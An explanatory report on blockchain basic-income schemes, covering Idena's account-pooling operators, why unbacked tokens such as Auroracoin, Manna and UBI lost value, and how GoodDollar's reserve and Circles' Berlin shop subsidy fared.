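Suppose the token loses half its value, so c and m fall to $1.50 each. The independent member loses $2 a session by running a node, while the pool still makes $196. The member's best choice is to switch off the node and keep only the 50 cents left from the session reward. Many members did switch off their nodes. In July 2022 midenaio counted about 1,400 validated members who took no part in running the network, and wrote that the income from a node did not cover its cost.

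Large pools also reduced everyone else's income. Idena issued a fixed number of tokens a day, so each account an operator added left less for the others.

### Who controlled the accounts in May 2022

The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. Between June 2021 and May 2022, independent accounts fell from 62% to 27% of the total. Their number did not collapse, staying between about 4,100 and 5,400, but the pools grew much faster. The table shows the position on 7 May 2022. (The reward and vote shares for small pools are what remains after subtracting the other rows.)

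| Accounts | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In pools of up to 15 | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In larger pools | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. They counted these as 23 separate operators because some pools had sent money to one another. The 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them, one Russian, one Indonesian and one of unknown origin, held about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

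The one-vote rule kept the pools from taking over the project's decisions, and independent members later used their majority to change how rewards worked. But at first, an operator could get around the rule by releasing accounts from a pool just before a vote. Ohlhaver and colleagues wrote that nobody had observed this, but Zen (2022) documented a case in *IIP-3*. On 17 November 2021, a vote on new software had stalled just short of the threshold when two pools released a significant number of accounts. Those accounts switched on their nodes, the change passed, and the accounts went back to their pools. Zen acknowledged that the operators may have meant well, but proposed that released accounts wait at least two full sessions before their votes counted, and Idena adopted the rule.

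### Exploitation or a service?

Operators said they were providing a service. A member working alone has to keep a computer running, have a stable connection at the right minute, update the software and exchange tokens for local money. A pool can do this more reliably and is less likely to lose an account over a missed session. A Russian operator said some people who had left were coming back. The Indonesian operator argued that Idena could not grow without pools, because many users wanted somebody to "serve" them.

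Blockchain records cannot show why a hundred accounts send their rewards to one address at the same moment. The accounts may belong to workers who have never heard of iDNA, or to friends who have asked the most technical of them to manage everything.

Ohlhaver and colleagues replied that after March 2021 nobody needed to give an operator a private key to join a pool. Yet all 31 large pools showed signs that the operator held the keys. For example, accounts joined or closed in batches and sent the operator money they had earned before joining. They argued that someone who understood the risk would be unlikely to hand over a key. They accepted one possible exception, which was that a well-informed person might pay a trusted operator to look after a key because doing so is a nuisance. But in that case they would expect operators to advertise and at least a few customers to complain or sue, and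 they found no such advertisements, complaints or lawsuits.

This lack of complaints is weak evidence. The researchers did not search the community's channels systematically, and a worker in Indonesia who was unhappy with the pay would probably complain to the recruiter, not on Idena's English-language forum. The researchers also pointed to weak courts in Russia, Indonesia and Egypt, but weak courts would discourage lawsuits whether or not the workers understood the arrangement.

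The operators' own statements are stronger evidence. The Russian and Indonesian operators, who together held about 14% of accounts, openly said they paid people to attend sessions, but payment doesn't show that the workers were deceived. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part. That pool never had more than 100 accounts, though, and it is unclear whether the children received money or thought they were playing a game.

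It is well established that a few operators controlled about 40% of the accounts. Most of the people behind those accounts were probably hired workers, but it is unknown how many understood what they were giving up. The operators' share could be higher than 40%, because another 84 pools, with 21.5% of accounts, were not examined. Those pools, like the 31 large ones, held little money per account on average, which would fit operators who cashed out regularly.

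Nikulin and Berman's holdings could bias the study in either direction. A founder has a reason to blame operators instead of the design, and token holders gained from the stake-based rewards that followed. But the findings were embarrassing for Idena and unlikely to raise the price of its token. Others can check the transactions, which are public, but not the private messages.

Even if every worker was content, this is a bad result for a basic income. The scheme was supposed to pay each person the same amount, but in the large pools it paid the operator, who decided what each person got.

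### Why a better test for humans would not have helped

Idena's test could show that a person was present, but not that the same person controlled the account. Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish between filtering out bots and filtering out "humans acting like bots", and argue that Idena did only the first. An iris scanner would have the same limitation, since a hired worker would pass the scan. In the attacker's calculation from the previous section, the cost of a fake account becomes the cost of a worker's time, and the chance of going undetected is close to 100% because the person is real.

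Idena made it risky to buy an account outright, so operators hired people by the session instead. Larger basic-income payments would make this more profitable, since the operator can keep whatever exceeds the local wage.

Ford, who calls the episode a "Puppet Pool Takeover", proposes a way for people to deceive whoever is controlling them. At an in-person event, each participant would enter a private booth and print one real credential and some fakes. The printer produces the parts of a real credential in a different order from the parts of a fake, so the participant knows which one is real but cannot prove it to anyone else. Someone under pressure can then hand over a fake. In a user study, 96% of participants understood what the fakes were for, and 53% said they would create one in real life.

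Ford designed fake credentials for voting, where a buyer cannot see which votes the system counts. They would work much less well for a basic income, because an operator holding one would find out it was fake on the first payday, when no money arrived.

### Paying by stake

By May 2022 the pools were selling their tokens as fast as they earned them, the price was falling, and members were openly discussing collapse. Nodes had dropped from 40% of the network to about 9% in under a year, which made the blockchain easier to attack.

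Idena responded by abandoning equal rewards. In March, *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022) proposed paying part of the session rewards in proportion to each account's stake raised to the power of 0.9, and letting members add to their stakes. *IIP-5* then applied the same formula to the rewards for running a node. Under this formula, an account with 100 times the stake earns 63 times as much, though votes stayed equal.

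A press release, AlexaBlockchain's *IDENA's Quadratic staking brings higher returns for smaller investors* (2022), dates the vote in favour to 29 August. The headline is true of the return on each token, but larger holders still gained far more in total. *IIP-5* includes a model of the change for the 618 independent members who were running nodes in one session period:

| Stake (iDNA) | Members | Average node reward before | Average node reward after |
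|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 419 | 46 | 44 |
| 500 to 10,000 | 174 | 45 | 252 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 22 | 47 | 1,670 |
| Over 100,000 | 3 | 49 | 3,655 |

Under the model, the share going to owners of pools with more than 50 accounts would fall from 47% to 32%, and independent members' share would rise from 6% to 22%. But the 25 largest holders would collect 43% of what the independent members received, and two-thirds of independent members would get slightly less than before. midenaio expected the new demand for iDNA to raise its price enough to leave everyone better off in dollars.

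The formula also still gives people a reason to control many accounts. Because the exponent is below one, somebody who splits 100,000 iDNA across 100 accounts earns 58% more than somebody who keeps it in one. midenaio acknowledged this and considered it partly a benefit, since pools would have to put money into each account.

Idena later tied rewards for invitations and extra puzzles to stakes as well, which *IIP-7* presented as a way to cut the income of large pools that did not stake. The Indonesian pool shut down after those changes, and the network of unknown origin died out after *IIP-5*. The falling token price may have contributed too, since a pool stops hiring when the reward no longer covers the wage. Some members soon exploited the new rules. In June 2023, *IIP-12* (midenaio, 2023) described members who accepted an invitation from somebody with a large stake, collected the bonus,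 closed the account and then looked for another invitation. Idena responded by locking the bonus for ten sessions.

Idena was still holding sessions in early 2025 and had completed about 150 by then. Its current size is unclear, but it probably shrank after the 2022 peak. The software had divided the network into four parts in October 2021 to handle more traffic, and by November 2022 the network was back to one part.

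### Can AI solve the puzzles now?

The FAQ still says that AI cannot match humans at the puzzles because they require common sense. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested this on 11,674 puzzles from Idena's early sessions. Humans had solved 95.3% of them, while the best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 77.9% and a combination of 15 models solved 85.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better when given another program's written descriptions of the pictures than when given the pictures themselves.

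Software with these scores would already pass most sessions. A member needs at least 60%, which means solving four of the six puzzles. If each puzzle is an independent trial, a model that solves 77.9% of them would pass the short test about 87% of the time, and the combination of models would pass about 95% of the time. Both would also average above the required 75% in the long run, although the single model would sometimes dip below it.

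Plesner and colleagues used puzzles from before August 2022, when Idena started adding visual noise to its pictures to confuse image-recognition software, so newer puzzles may be harder for AI. But the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models, but these can probably solve the older puzzles about as well as people do, in which case an operator using one would no longer have to hire anyone.

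## Why did tokens issued without backing lose their value?

Even a perfect identity check determines only who receives the tokens. Their value depends on whether anyone will buy them, and most schemes had no reserve to buy them back.

Suppose a scheme pays 10,000 people one token an hour, or 8,760 tokens a year each. Everyone sells everything, and outside buyers spend $100,000 on the token over the year. The buyers get 87.6 million tokens for their money, so the price is about $0.0011 and each member gets $10. In general, if buyers spend B and each of N members sells a tokens:

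price = B ÷ (N × a)

income per member = price × a = B ÷ N

The number of tokens issued doesn't change how many dollars members receive. If the scheme pays ten tokens an hour instead of one, the price falls to a tenth and each member still gets $10. If membership doubles and buyers spend no more than before, each member gets $5. For 10,000 people to receive a dollar a day, buyers have to spend $3.65 million every year.

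Members usually get less than this because founders, investors and traders are also selling and receive some of the same $100,000. Scott Santens, a basic income campaigner who supported the scheme, explained that someone who bought $10,000 worth of Manna would be buying it from people around the world who needed ordinary money. The scheme is therefore a kind of charity in which buyers donate money and get tokens as receipts.

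### What can raise the price for a while

Speculators can push members' income well above $10. If they spend an extra $300,000 in the first year, hoping to sell later at a profit, each member gets $40. If they then sell in the second year, when other buyers spend only the usual $100,000, each member gets about $5.70. Each member has received about $45.70 over the two years instead of $20, but the speculators have lost about $257,000, and few people will keep buying a token on those terms. Speculators who sell early enough to make a profit take money that later buyers would otherwise have paid to members.

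Loyal members can also raise the price by holding on to their tokens, but this subsidises the members who sell. If half the members sell nothing in the first year, the other half get $20 each. If the holders then sell two years' worth at once, they get about $13 for both years, while the members who sold each year get about $27.

Burning tokens means destroying them to make the rest scarcer. If somebody buys tokens to burn them, the sellers receive the money, as they would from any other buyer. The scheme keeps issuing new tokens, which replace the burned ones.

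For the income to last, people would need a continuing reason to hold the token, as shops have for keeping cash in the till. If they hold $1 million worth and want to hold 5% more each year, the scheme can issue $50,000 of new tokens annually without lowering the price. That is $5 a year for each of 10,000 members. *Global Income Coin*, a proposal from a Swiss nonprofit, aimed to pay everyone in the world roughly a dollar a day, or $2,860 billion a year, with the revenue from creating money. If holdings grew 5% a year, people would have to hold about $57 trillion of the coin to fund those payments.

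### Auroracoin's $380 gift

Auroracoin's creator, who used the pseudonym Baldur Friggjar Óðinsson, offered it to Icelanders as an alternative to the króna. The government had restricted the movement of money abroad since the banking collapse of 2008. Óðinsson set aside 10.5 million coins, half of all that would ever exist, to give 31.8 to every citizen.

Auroracoin's price peaked before any Icelander had received a coin. IBTimes UK put the peak at about $100, while Gizmodo's *No, a Cryptocurrency Can’t Fix a Broken Economy* put it at just over $30. At the higher price the currency was nominally worth more than $1 billion, but that total included millions of unclaimed coins. On the eve of the handout, according to IBTimes UK's *Auroracoin Airdrop* (2014), the price was down to $11.60 and a citizen's share was worth $380. The authorities had already warned the public, in the Central Bank of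 Iceland's *Public warning concerning virtual currency* (2014), that holders had no claim on the issuer.

Auroracoin claims opened on 25 March 2014, and 2,600 people collected their coins in the first 12 hours. The price roughly halved within a day. CoinDesk's *Price of Iceland's Auroracoin Falls 50% Against Bitcoin After Airdrop* (2014) found few sell orders on one exchange for exactly 31.8 coins, the amount each Icelander could claim, which suggests that most of the early sellers already owned some. If so, these sellers took money that Icelanders might have received by selling later.

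| Date | Price of one coin | Value of 31.8 coins |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2014 | About $12 | $380 |
| Early April 2014 | About $3 | $95 |
| Late April 2014 | $0.60 | $19 |
| July 2014 | About $0.10 | $3 |
| Early 2015 | $0.016 | $0.51 |

An Icelander who sold the coins immediately could have bought a decent phone with the money, but a year later the coins would not have paid for a cup of coffee. Some people spent them locally. Businesses accepted them for whale-watching trips, legal services and bespoke suits. One person bought a car, and The Reykjavík Grapevine (2014) reported that a man had bought bacon.

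Just over 9% of citizens had claimed the money by early April, according to Fortune's *Inside the world of national cryptocurrencies* (2014), and the figure had barely passed 10% when the first round ended in July. Óðinsson still called the result a "resounding success" and blamed the price bubble for raising expectations and encouraging people to cash out. The bubble probably did both, but if every Icelander had sold their share for $380, buyers would have needed about $125 million, and the currency had nothing to attract that much money except the hope that the price would rise.

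For the second round, the developers increased each claim from 18.18 coins to about 182. Digiconomist's *How Auroracoin was set up to fail* reports that the price immediately fell from a little over 10 cents to about 5 cents. A new claim was worth about $9.50, still more than an old one, but coins kept from the first round lost about half their value. Digiconomist also calculated that 16% of the early claims came from addresses that had collected at least three shares. A member of the project's team knew many people who had persuaded their whole family to hand over their coins.

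The blockchain also split into competing versions shortly after the launch, payments took a long time to confirm, and Óðinsson stopped speaking to the press. One case cannot show how much each problem contributed to the token's decline, though the price had halved before most of them could have mattered.

### Grantcoin and Manna

Grantcoin, the original version of Manna, issued its money much more slowly. Eric Stetson's nonprofit launched it in 2015, planning to increase the supply by 3.5% a year and share the new coins among verified applicants. According to BIEN, an international basic income network, the nonprofit said it spent 80% of the value of its donations on supporting the price.

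The first payment, in mid-2016, went to 255 people and was worth $3.80 each. The second, that October, went to about 750 people. The coin's price had doubled, but each person received about half as many coins, so the payment was worth $3.82. BIEN reports that referral bonuses raised the average to $7.03, which meant that nearly half of the coins were rewards for recruiting others.

Grantcoin's price rose more than sixteenfold during the cryptocurrency boom of 2017 and reached $0.011 early in 2018. Anyone who had kept the 7,649 coins from October 2016 then had about $84 worth. Santens, who had received all five payments, valued each at about $75 in *Whitepaper and wallet now available for Universal Basic Income cryptocurrency "Manna"* (2018) and called the scheme a realistic way to provide basic incomes anywhere in the world immediately. The charity GiveDirectly was paying villagers in Kenya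 about $22 a month, so one Grantcoin payment was worth more than three months of that income.

But a market price is only what the latest buyer paid. By then the project had more than 6,000 verified accounts. If each had tried to sell 7,000 coins at $0.011, buyers would have needed to spend more than $450,000, and the price would almost certainly have fallen before most people had sold.

Manna replaced Grantcoin in 2018 and reached far more people, but Stetson told Breaker that a year of payments would probably be worth a few dollars at most. Jake Vartanian, a blockchain consultant, doubted that a poor recipient could spend even that, because a trader in India who was offered manna would have no way to judge its value.

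By 2025, members could claim one token a day but could not sell it. *İnsanlık İçin Koruma* (Yertüm, 2026), a Turkish study of the project, explains that exchanges did not list the token because nobody had funded a market in it. The study also reports that under the project's 2017 plan, basic income and growth incentives accounted for only 8% of the coins in circulation, while the company developing the platform had 36% and the founders had 15%. The share for basic income was to reach 30% by 2027. If buyers had come, recipients would have had to compete with these other holders to sell their tokens.

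### The UBI token

The best-known attempt was UBI, a token paid to members of Proof of Humanity, the register that people join by submitting a video and a deposit. Santiago Siri's organisation, Democracy Earth, created the token with Kleros, and it went live on 10 March 2021. Every verified person received one token an hour for as long as their registration lasted, and the total supply had no limit.

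The project also created 10 million tokens at the start, equal to a year's payments to 1,140 members. According to CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site, early contributors got 20% of them, a community treasury got 40%, and the other 40% was set aside to reward people who put money into the token's markets. Those markets were mostly on Uniswap, where a program holds a pool of two currencies and trades one for the other. Selling UBI takes ether, the currency of Ethereum, out of the pool and lowers the price of UBI, while buying it adds ether and raises the price.

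| Date | Price of one token | Value of a month's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | At least $0.28 | $200 or more |
| July 2021 | $0.047 | $34 |
| September 2021 | $0.039 | $28 |
| 19 October 2021, at the peak | $1.39 | $1,001 |
| Late 2021 | $0.12 | $86 |
| May 2026 | $0.000107 | $0.08 |

The spring price is an inference from a report by CriptoNoticias that members received hundreds of dollars a month at first. CriptoNoticias (2021) reported from a conference in September 2021 that Siri hoped to keep the payment between $200 and $300 a month. *Universal Basic Income for Humanity* (Siri, 2022) puts the number of recipients at nearly 20,000 by October 2022. Keeping the payment in that range for all of them would have required buyers to spend $48–72 million a year.

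One buyer caused the October peak. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, had joined the register in July. On 19 October he sold joke currencies that their promoters had sent him unasked, spent 50 ether (almost $200,000) on 1.87 million UBI tokens and burned them. Gfinity Esports reported that the price of UBI jumped from $0.03 to $1.39 and was down to $0.12 an hour later. Buterin's sales also cut the prices of the joke currencies by 10% to 55%, so their holders bore part of the cost.

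According to Gadgets 360 (2021), Buterin burned 8% of the supply, which implies that about 21 million tokens remained. A $200,000 purchase had brought their nominal value to $30 million at the peak price of $1.39. Members who sold quickly did well, but most could not have sold near that price. The shortage did not last, because a scheme with 10,000 members issues 1.87 million tokens in under eight days.

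The project also tried to create steady demand for UBI. Depositors could put ether or dollar-linked tokens into interest-earning funds, and half the interest went towards buying and burning UBI. The ether fund reached its limit of 400 ether, worth about $1.7 million. At 3% interest a year, it would have spent about $25,000 annually on tokens, or $2.50 for each of 10,000 members. This was a small version of the reserve that backed GoodDollar.

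Santens argued in *Proof of Humanity and the Universal Basic Income Coin* that the late 2021 payment of $86 a month could change lives in Kenya or Uganda. That was nearly four times what GiveDirectly had been paying there. But joining required a refundable deposit of 0.128 ether, more than $500 at the time, and a fee of at least 0.01 ether, about $42. A member earned the fee back in two weeks with the token at 12 cents, but would have needed nearly a year at half a cent, and members had to renew every year.

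A year's payment of UBI tokens is now worth about 94 cents. In a discussion on the project's forum titled *What can be done to increase UBI value?*, one member asked whether to burn more tokens. The reply was to "find utility for it", meaning to persuade other projects to accept UBI as payment.

### Was the wider market to blame?

Defenders can fairly say that early recipients gained. They were given the tokens, so they could lose only the joining fee and the time spent registering, while people who bought at the top bore the losses. The payments also attracted people to the register, as intended, and a register of nearly 20,000 people may have been worth having whatever happened to the price. But the falling price also hurt the project. MEDLab's *Proof of Humanity DAO* (2026), a case study by a research group at the University of Colorado Boulder, lists the fall among the causes of the quarrels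 that split the community in 2022.

The general fall in cryptocurrency prices in 2022 is a weak explanation for the UBI token's loss of value. Ether is a good comparison because UBI traded directly against it, so a fall in ether would lower UBI's dollar price even if nothing else changed. When Santens wrote in late 2021, ether was at $4,200 and UBI at $0.12. On 10 May 2026, FX Empire listed ether at $2,360 and UBI at about $0.000107, a loss of 44% for ether and 99.9% for UBI. If UBI had fallen by the same percentage as ether, it would have been worth nearly seven cents, and a month's payments would have come to $49 instead of eight cents.

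These prices are more than four years apart, so they cannot show how much of the fall happened during 2022. But UBI had already lost most of its value before then. In July 2021 CriptoNoticias blamed the general slump that had begun in May, which was reasonable at the time. By October ether had recovered to about $4,000, but UBI was lower than in July, at three cents just before Buterin's purchase.

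By the middle of 2026 the market had almost disappeared. CoinGecko's *Universal Basic Income* valued all the tokens at $996 in total and recorded $8.53 of trading in one day. That valuation is probably too low, because it counts only 10.3 million tokens, barely more than the number the project created before anyone registered. Counting 200 million tokens would raise the valuation to about $19,000.

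Ether may be too demanding a comparison for UBI. Many small tokens from 2021 also became almost worthless, and UBI may have done no worse than they did. That would suggest its designers were not unusually incompetent, but recipients who needed to buy food would be no better off.

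## Did a reserve or a subsidy keep the payments worth something?

Two schemes let people exchange their tokens for ordinary money. GoodDollar kept a reserve to buy back its token, and Circles paid euros to Berlin shops that accepted its token. Both methods worked for a while. GoodDollar's token was worth more in late 2022 than at its launch in 2020, despite that year's slump in cryptocurrency prices. But the basic income came to only about half a cent a day, and an attacker emptied the reserve in December 2023. In Berlin, shops exchanged 90% of their tokens for euros, and the cooperative behind the programme ran out of money and closed.

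### How GoodDollar's reserve works

GoodDollar started paying out its token, G$, in 2020 with the backing of eToro, an online trading company. It originally asked supporters to give up only the interest on their savings. In the project's white paper, *GoodDollar*, by Assia, Bariach and colleagues, a supporter deposits, say, $1,000 in a lending program on a blockchain and can withdraw it later. The interest goes into the reserve, a smart contract that creates new G$ against that interest. Verified members claim some of the new tokens each day.

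Anyone can also buy G$ from the reserve with dollar-linked tokens or sell G$ back to it. The contract creates the tokens it sells, destroys the ones it buys, and sets the price with a formula from GoodDollar's *Appendix* to the white paper:

price = R ÷ (S × r)

R is the value of the reserve, S is the number of G$ in existence, and r is the reserve ratio, the share of the tokens' total value that the reserve covers. Suppose the reserve holds $50,000, there are a billion G$, and r is 0.5. Each token then costs $0.0001, and the tokens are nominally worth $100,000 in total, twice what the reserve could pay out.

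GoodDollar began with a reserve ratio, r, of 1, so every token was fully backed, and the contract then lowered r a little every day. GoodDollar's *Monetary Tools and Controls* gives the example of a 10% annual cut, which takes r from 1 to 0.9 after one year and 0.81 after two. Each cut lets the contract create more tokens at the same price without any new money coming in. This reduces the money behind each token, but holders notice only when many of them want to sell.

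### Who gets the money if people sell

Every sale takes money out of the reserve and lowers the price for the next seller. If r is 0.5 and holders sell 1% of all tokens, the reserve loses about 2% of its money. In general, selling a fraction f of the supply pays out:

R × (1 − (1 − f)^(1/r))

The table applies this to a case in which holders sell half of all tokens back to the reserve, and later the other half. It leaves out any charge for selling.

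| Reserve ratio | Paid to the first half | Left for the second half | Price after the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Unchanged |
| 0.69 | 63% | 37% | Down 27% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | Down 50% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | Down 94% |

At a ratio of 0.5, the half of holders who sell last get a third as much as the half who sell first for the same number of tokens. This gives everybody a reason to sell early if they expect others to sell, as in a bank run. *Reserve Ratio*, the Bonding Curve Research Group's guide to such pricing rules, states more generally that the system is more stable the closer the ratio is to 1.

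The ratio was 69% in November 2022, according to Fernandez, in *[GIP-11] GoodDollar V3*, a proposal to members. It was falling by 20% a year, and members voted to slow the decline to 15%. At that rate, it would have been about 58% by December 2023, when the first half of sellers could have taken 70% of the reserve.

No such run seems to have happened before the theft. G$ launched at $0.0001 and was at $0.000173 in November 2022, when the UBI token had already lost most of its value. Under the formula, neither donated interest nor newly created basic income changes the price, so apart from a small effect of the 3% charge on sales, the price rose because people had bought more G$ from the reserve than they had sold back. It is unclear who bought the tokens, or whether they wanted to use them or speculate on them.

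### How much the donated interest paid for

At first, the contract rewarded supporters with G$ equal in value to their interest, so they were not donating it. In the *Appendix*'s example, supporters' deposits earn $2,736 in a day. With the token at $1 and a ratio of 80%, the contract creates 3,420 tokens, gives 2,736 to the supporters and leaves 684 for the basic income. Supporters who sold their rewards could take most of the interest back out.

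The real results were worse for claimants. Fernandez reported that the interest had produced $17,462 of basic income, while supporters had earned rewards worth $76,235. Only 16 supporters had deposited money, and $1 million of the $1.2 million total came from eToro, which did not count towards the rewards. The others were earning between 36% and 41% a year in G$. Members voted to abolish the rewards, which had not attracted the ordinary savers they were meant for.

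The interest had paid for about 100 million G$ by then. GoodDollar had distributed over 4 billion G$ by March 2026, so most of the basic income probably came from the falling reserve ratio rather than from interest.

### A face scan for every member

GoodDollar scans people's faces to stop them from claiming twice. It decided against government documents because many people without bank accounts do not have them, as its *Identity Issue* explains. In 2020 the app scanned members when they joined and every two weeks after that, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec 3d face biometrics selected to balance privacy and security*.

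The software, made by a company called FaceTec, makes a map of each new face, which GoodDollar compares with all the others on file. GoodDollar's *Welcome to GoodDocs!* states that the project stores the maps without links to names or accounts. It also quotes an error rate of one false match in 4.2 million and concludes that the system can tell up to 4.2 million faces apart.

If that is the error rate for a single comparison, the conclusion is wrong. Someone joining a register of 640,000 people is compared with every one of them, so the chance of at least one false match would be about 14%. With 4.2 million people it would be 63%. GoodDollar may apply a stricter threshold to these searches, but it is unclear how often the check turns away honest people or how many duplicates it misses.

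A face scan also cannot stop puppeteering, but GoodDollar's payments have been too small to make it worthwhile.

### Half a cent a day

The figures for GoodDollar's users and payments all come from the project itself. In a series of blog posts, it reported that more than 910,000 people had claimed G$ by March 2026 and valued 445.7 million G$ at about $50,000, or $0.000112 each (GoodDollar, 2026). The 4 billion G$ paid out since 2020 would be worth about $450,000 at that price, or $690,000 at the higher price of November 2022. That is between 50 and 75 cents for each person who ever claimed.

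Regular claimants received more, because the contract divides each day's pool among the people who claim that day. Over roughly five and a half years, 4 billion G$ is about 2 million a day. If 50,000 people claim daily, the figure on GoodDollar's home page, each gets about 40 G$, worth 0.4 to 0.7 cents, or about two dollars over a year of daily claims.

A survey cited in GoodDollar's documentation found that 43% of users live in households with incomes below $5,000 a year. For a household earning $5,000, a payment of half a cent a day adds less than 0.04% to its income. All the users surveyed considered cryptocurrency pivotal to their financial goals, which suggests that the survey reached mainly enthusiasts.

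Some of the user numbers are inconsistent. The documentation listed 624,100 claimants in September 2023, but its figures for the 11 leading countries add up to 821,200. The home page lists 100,000 monthly users but, further down, more than 110,000 weekly users.

### What a dollar a day would cost

Paying one dollar a day to 640,000 people costs $234 million a year. At a yield of 4%, that requires deposits of about $5.8 billion, nearly 5,000 times the $1.2 million that supporters had put in by November 2022. At the same yield, the $1.2 million earned about $48,000 a year, or 7.5 cents per person. Paying 910,000 people would require deposits of $8.3 billion.

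A low reserve ratio reduces the deposits needed only while members keep their tokens. At a ratio of 0.5, each dollar of interest creates two dollars' worth of G$, so half the deposits can fund the same payments. But if members sell each day's payment to buy food, as people who need a basic income would, the reserve has to pay out the full $234 million every year.

The method also costs donors more than it seems to. They give up $234 million a year in interest, exactly the cost of the payments, although they have the advantage of keeping their savings. If they gave away the $5.8 billion in deposits outright instead, it would fund the same payments for 25 years even without earning interest.

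### The theft and the relaunch

In December 2023 an attacker exploited a flaw in GoodDollar's software and drained the reserve. The project's guardians, a small group with emergency powers, paused the contract. Holders could no longer sell the project's token, G$, to the reserve, although GoodDollar's documentation described the token as "always liquid". Nobody could create new tokens for the basic income either.

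The price of G$ fell on the exchanges where people still traded it. Members described the effects in the forum discussion that followed *Protocol Redeployment Plan*, a post by Muñoz, a volunteer moderator. Laboso Wambogo, who promoted GoodDollar in Kenya, wrote that the monthly pay for this work had once covered a month's mobile data and some travel, but now did not even cover the data. People in Wambogo's community who had kept savings in G$ had lost money, and traders no longer knew what to charge.

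Another member suggested fixing the basic income in dollars, for example at 50 cents a day, which would cost about $9 million a year for 50,000 claimants. Locking up half of each payment to feed the reserve, as was also suggested, would not have raised any outside money.

In October 2024, GoodDollar (2024) proposed restarting the reserve at the launch price of $0.0001 and raising the charge for selling G$ from 3% to 10%, so that holders would not all sell at once. One member objected that people who wanted their money back had no real choice but to vote in favour.

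On 27 March 2025, members approved a plan to replace this one, with no votes against. Good Labs Foundation's *[GIP-24] GoodDollar V4* (2025) kept the price and the 10% charge but moved the reserve to Celo, a blockchain with lower fees, and gave it $200,000 in dollar-linked tokens. It limited net withdrawals to $40,000 a week and $80,000 a month. The charge would fall one percentage point at a time, to no less than 5%, if less than 20% of the reserve flowed out over two months.

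The limits slow a run but do not prevent one, since withdrawals at the maximum rate would empty the reserve in two and a half months. The 10% charge also falls on the people the scheme is supposed to help, because claimants who need cash lose a tenth of their payment when they sell to the reserve.

The relaunch also changed who pays for the basic income. The new reserve began with no interest-earning deposits, and the plan left the choice of any future ones to a later vote. *How GoodDollar Works*, the project's current description of the system, says the reserve's money comes mainly from people who buy G$, with donated interest as an additional source. GoodDollar therefore now depends mostly on buyers, as the schemes without a reserve do.

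Lowering the ratio can create only a little basic income from a reserve of this size. The plan does not give the ratio at the relaunch, but if it was 0.5, the tokens would be nominally worth $400,000. Cutting the ratio by 10% a year would then create new tokens worth about $44,000. Under the plan, 90% of these go to the basic income, so each of 50,000 daily claimants would get about 80 cents a year.

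Grants have kept the project going. In October 2025 the XDC Network, another blockchain, gave it $900,000, according to the network's *XDC Weekly Oct 5*. The XDC Foundation funded a second reserve of $200,000, which opened on that network in March 2026. By June the implied price of G$ was $0.000112, slightly above the relaunch price, so the new reserves had held its value for over a year.

GoodDollar has also been paying software developers to create uses for the token. Between February and May 2026 it gave nine teams 445.7 million G$, equal to about a ninth of all the basic income it had ever paid out. By GoodDollar's count, the teams' products generated 31 million G$ of useful transactions, worth about $3,500. Users of one product, a Nigerian savings app, spent 800,000 G$ (about $90) on utility bills and airtime. These figures cover only three months, and products may take longer to attract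 users.

### Circles' personal tokens

Circles opened in October 2020 on what is now the Gnosis Chain, a blockchain with much lower fees than Ethereum, where the fee to pay for a coffee could have been €20. So many people tried to join that the servers crashed. Circles had about 200,000 accounts by the time of *Universal basic income on blockchain* (2024), a case study by two researchers in Athens and the fullest description of the project.

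Each member of Circles issues a separate currency. Once three existing members have marked Rosa as trusted, her account creates one Rosa token an hour. Trusting her means agreeing to accept her tokens as payment. Suppose Rosa wants to buy bread from a baker who doesn't know her but trusts her friend Amir. The software looks for a chain of trust linking Rosa to the baker. Amir trusts Rosa, so her tokens go to him, and the same number of his tokens go to the baker.

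Circles doesn't need a register of unique people because fake accounts only matter if somebody trusts them. A cheat can open a hundred accounts, but their tokens buy nothing until a real member agrees to accept them. If Amir carelessly trusts one, its owner can swap worthless tokens for Amir's good ones until Amir has none left. The careless member bears that loss, whereas everyone shares it when a fake account gets into a register. But Rosa has to know people who already use Circles, and she can shop only with sellers she can reach through a chain of trust.

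Circles also charges demurrage of 7% a year on all balances, as some older local currencies did. An account receives 8,760 tokens a year, so an unused balance rises towards a ceiling of about 125,000 tokens (8,760 ÷ 0.07), where the charge cancels out the income. The charge also helps latecomers catch up with early members. The case study's figure of about 14 years for accounts to converge on this ceiling is wrong. An unused balance would reach about 80,000 tokens in that time and would take more than 30 years to reach 90% of the ceiling.

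### Euros for shops in Berlin

Members were supposed to exchange their tokens only for goods and services, not for ordinary money. Few shops would accept tokens on those terms, so in July 2021 a cooperative called Circles Coop began to subsidise businesses in Berlin. Customers paid in Circles, and the cooperative exchanged the shops' tokens for euros. Bicycle repairers, yoga studios, saunas, small farmers and cooperative supermarkets joined. The money came from more than €2.3 million in donations, which also paid the salaries of two full-time and eight part-time employees.

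The organisers hoped the shops would spend most of their tokens at other shops, but the shops exchanged 90% of them for euros, so in practice the currency worked like a voucher redeemed with donors' money. If customers spend 100 tokens, the shops exchange 90 and spend 10 at other shops, which exchange nine and spend one, and so on. The cooperative ends up buying back all 100 tokens, which lead to only about 111 tokens' worth of sales. If the shops had exchanged half, the same tokens would have led to 200 tokens' worth.

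Some businesses also raised their prices in Circles beyond what members could afford, probably because customers received the tokens free and shops could exchange them for euros, so a shop gained by charging more. The subsidy therefore helped residents less than its cost in euros would suggest, though it is unclear by how much.

The cooperative ran out of money and closed in January 2024, according to the case study, or in December 2023, according to *Impact of a Blockchain-based Universal Basic Income Pilot* (Longo, Criscione and colleagues, 2025). The €2.3 million could have paid about 640 people €300 a month for a year, though some of it was spent on building software that others can reuse.

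### Why did the shops cash out?

The case study attributes the problem to the lack of any production behind the currency. It argues that a new means of payment can't change an economy while the farms, factories and supply chains stay the same. It recommends connecting Circles to cooperatives that make things people need, with help from the state.

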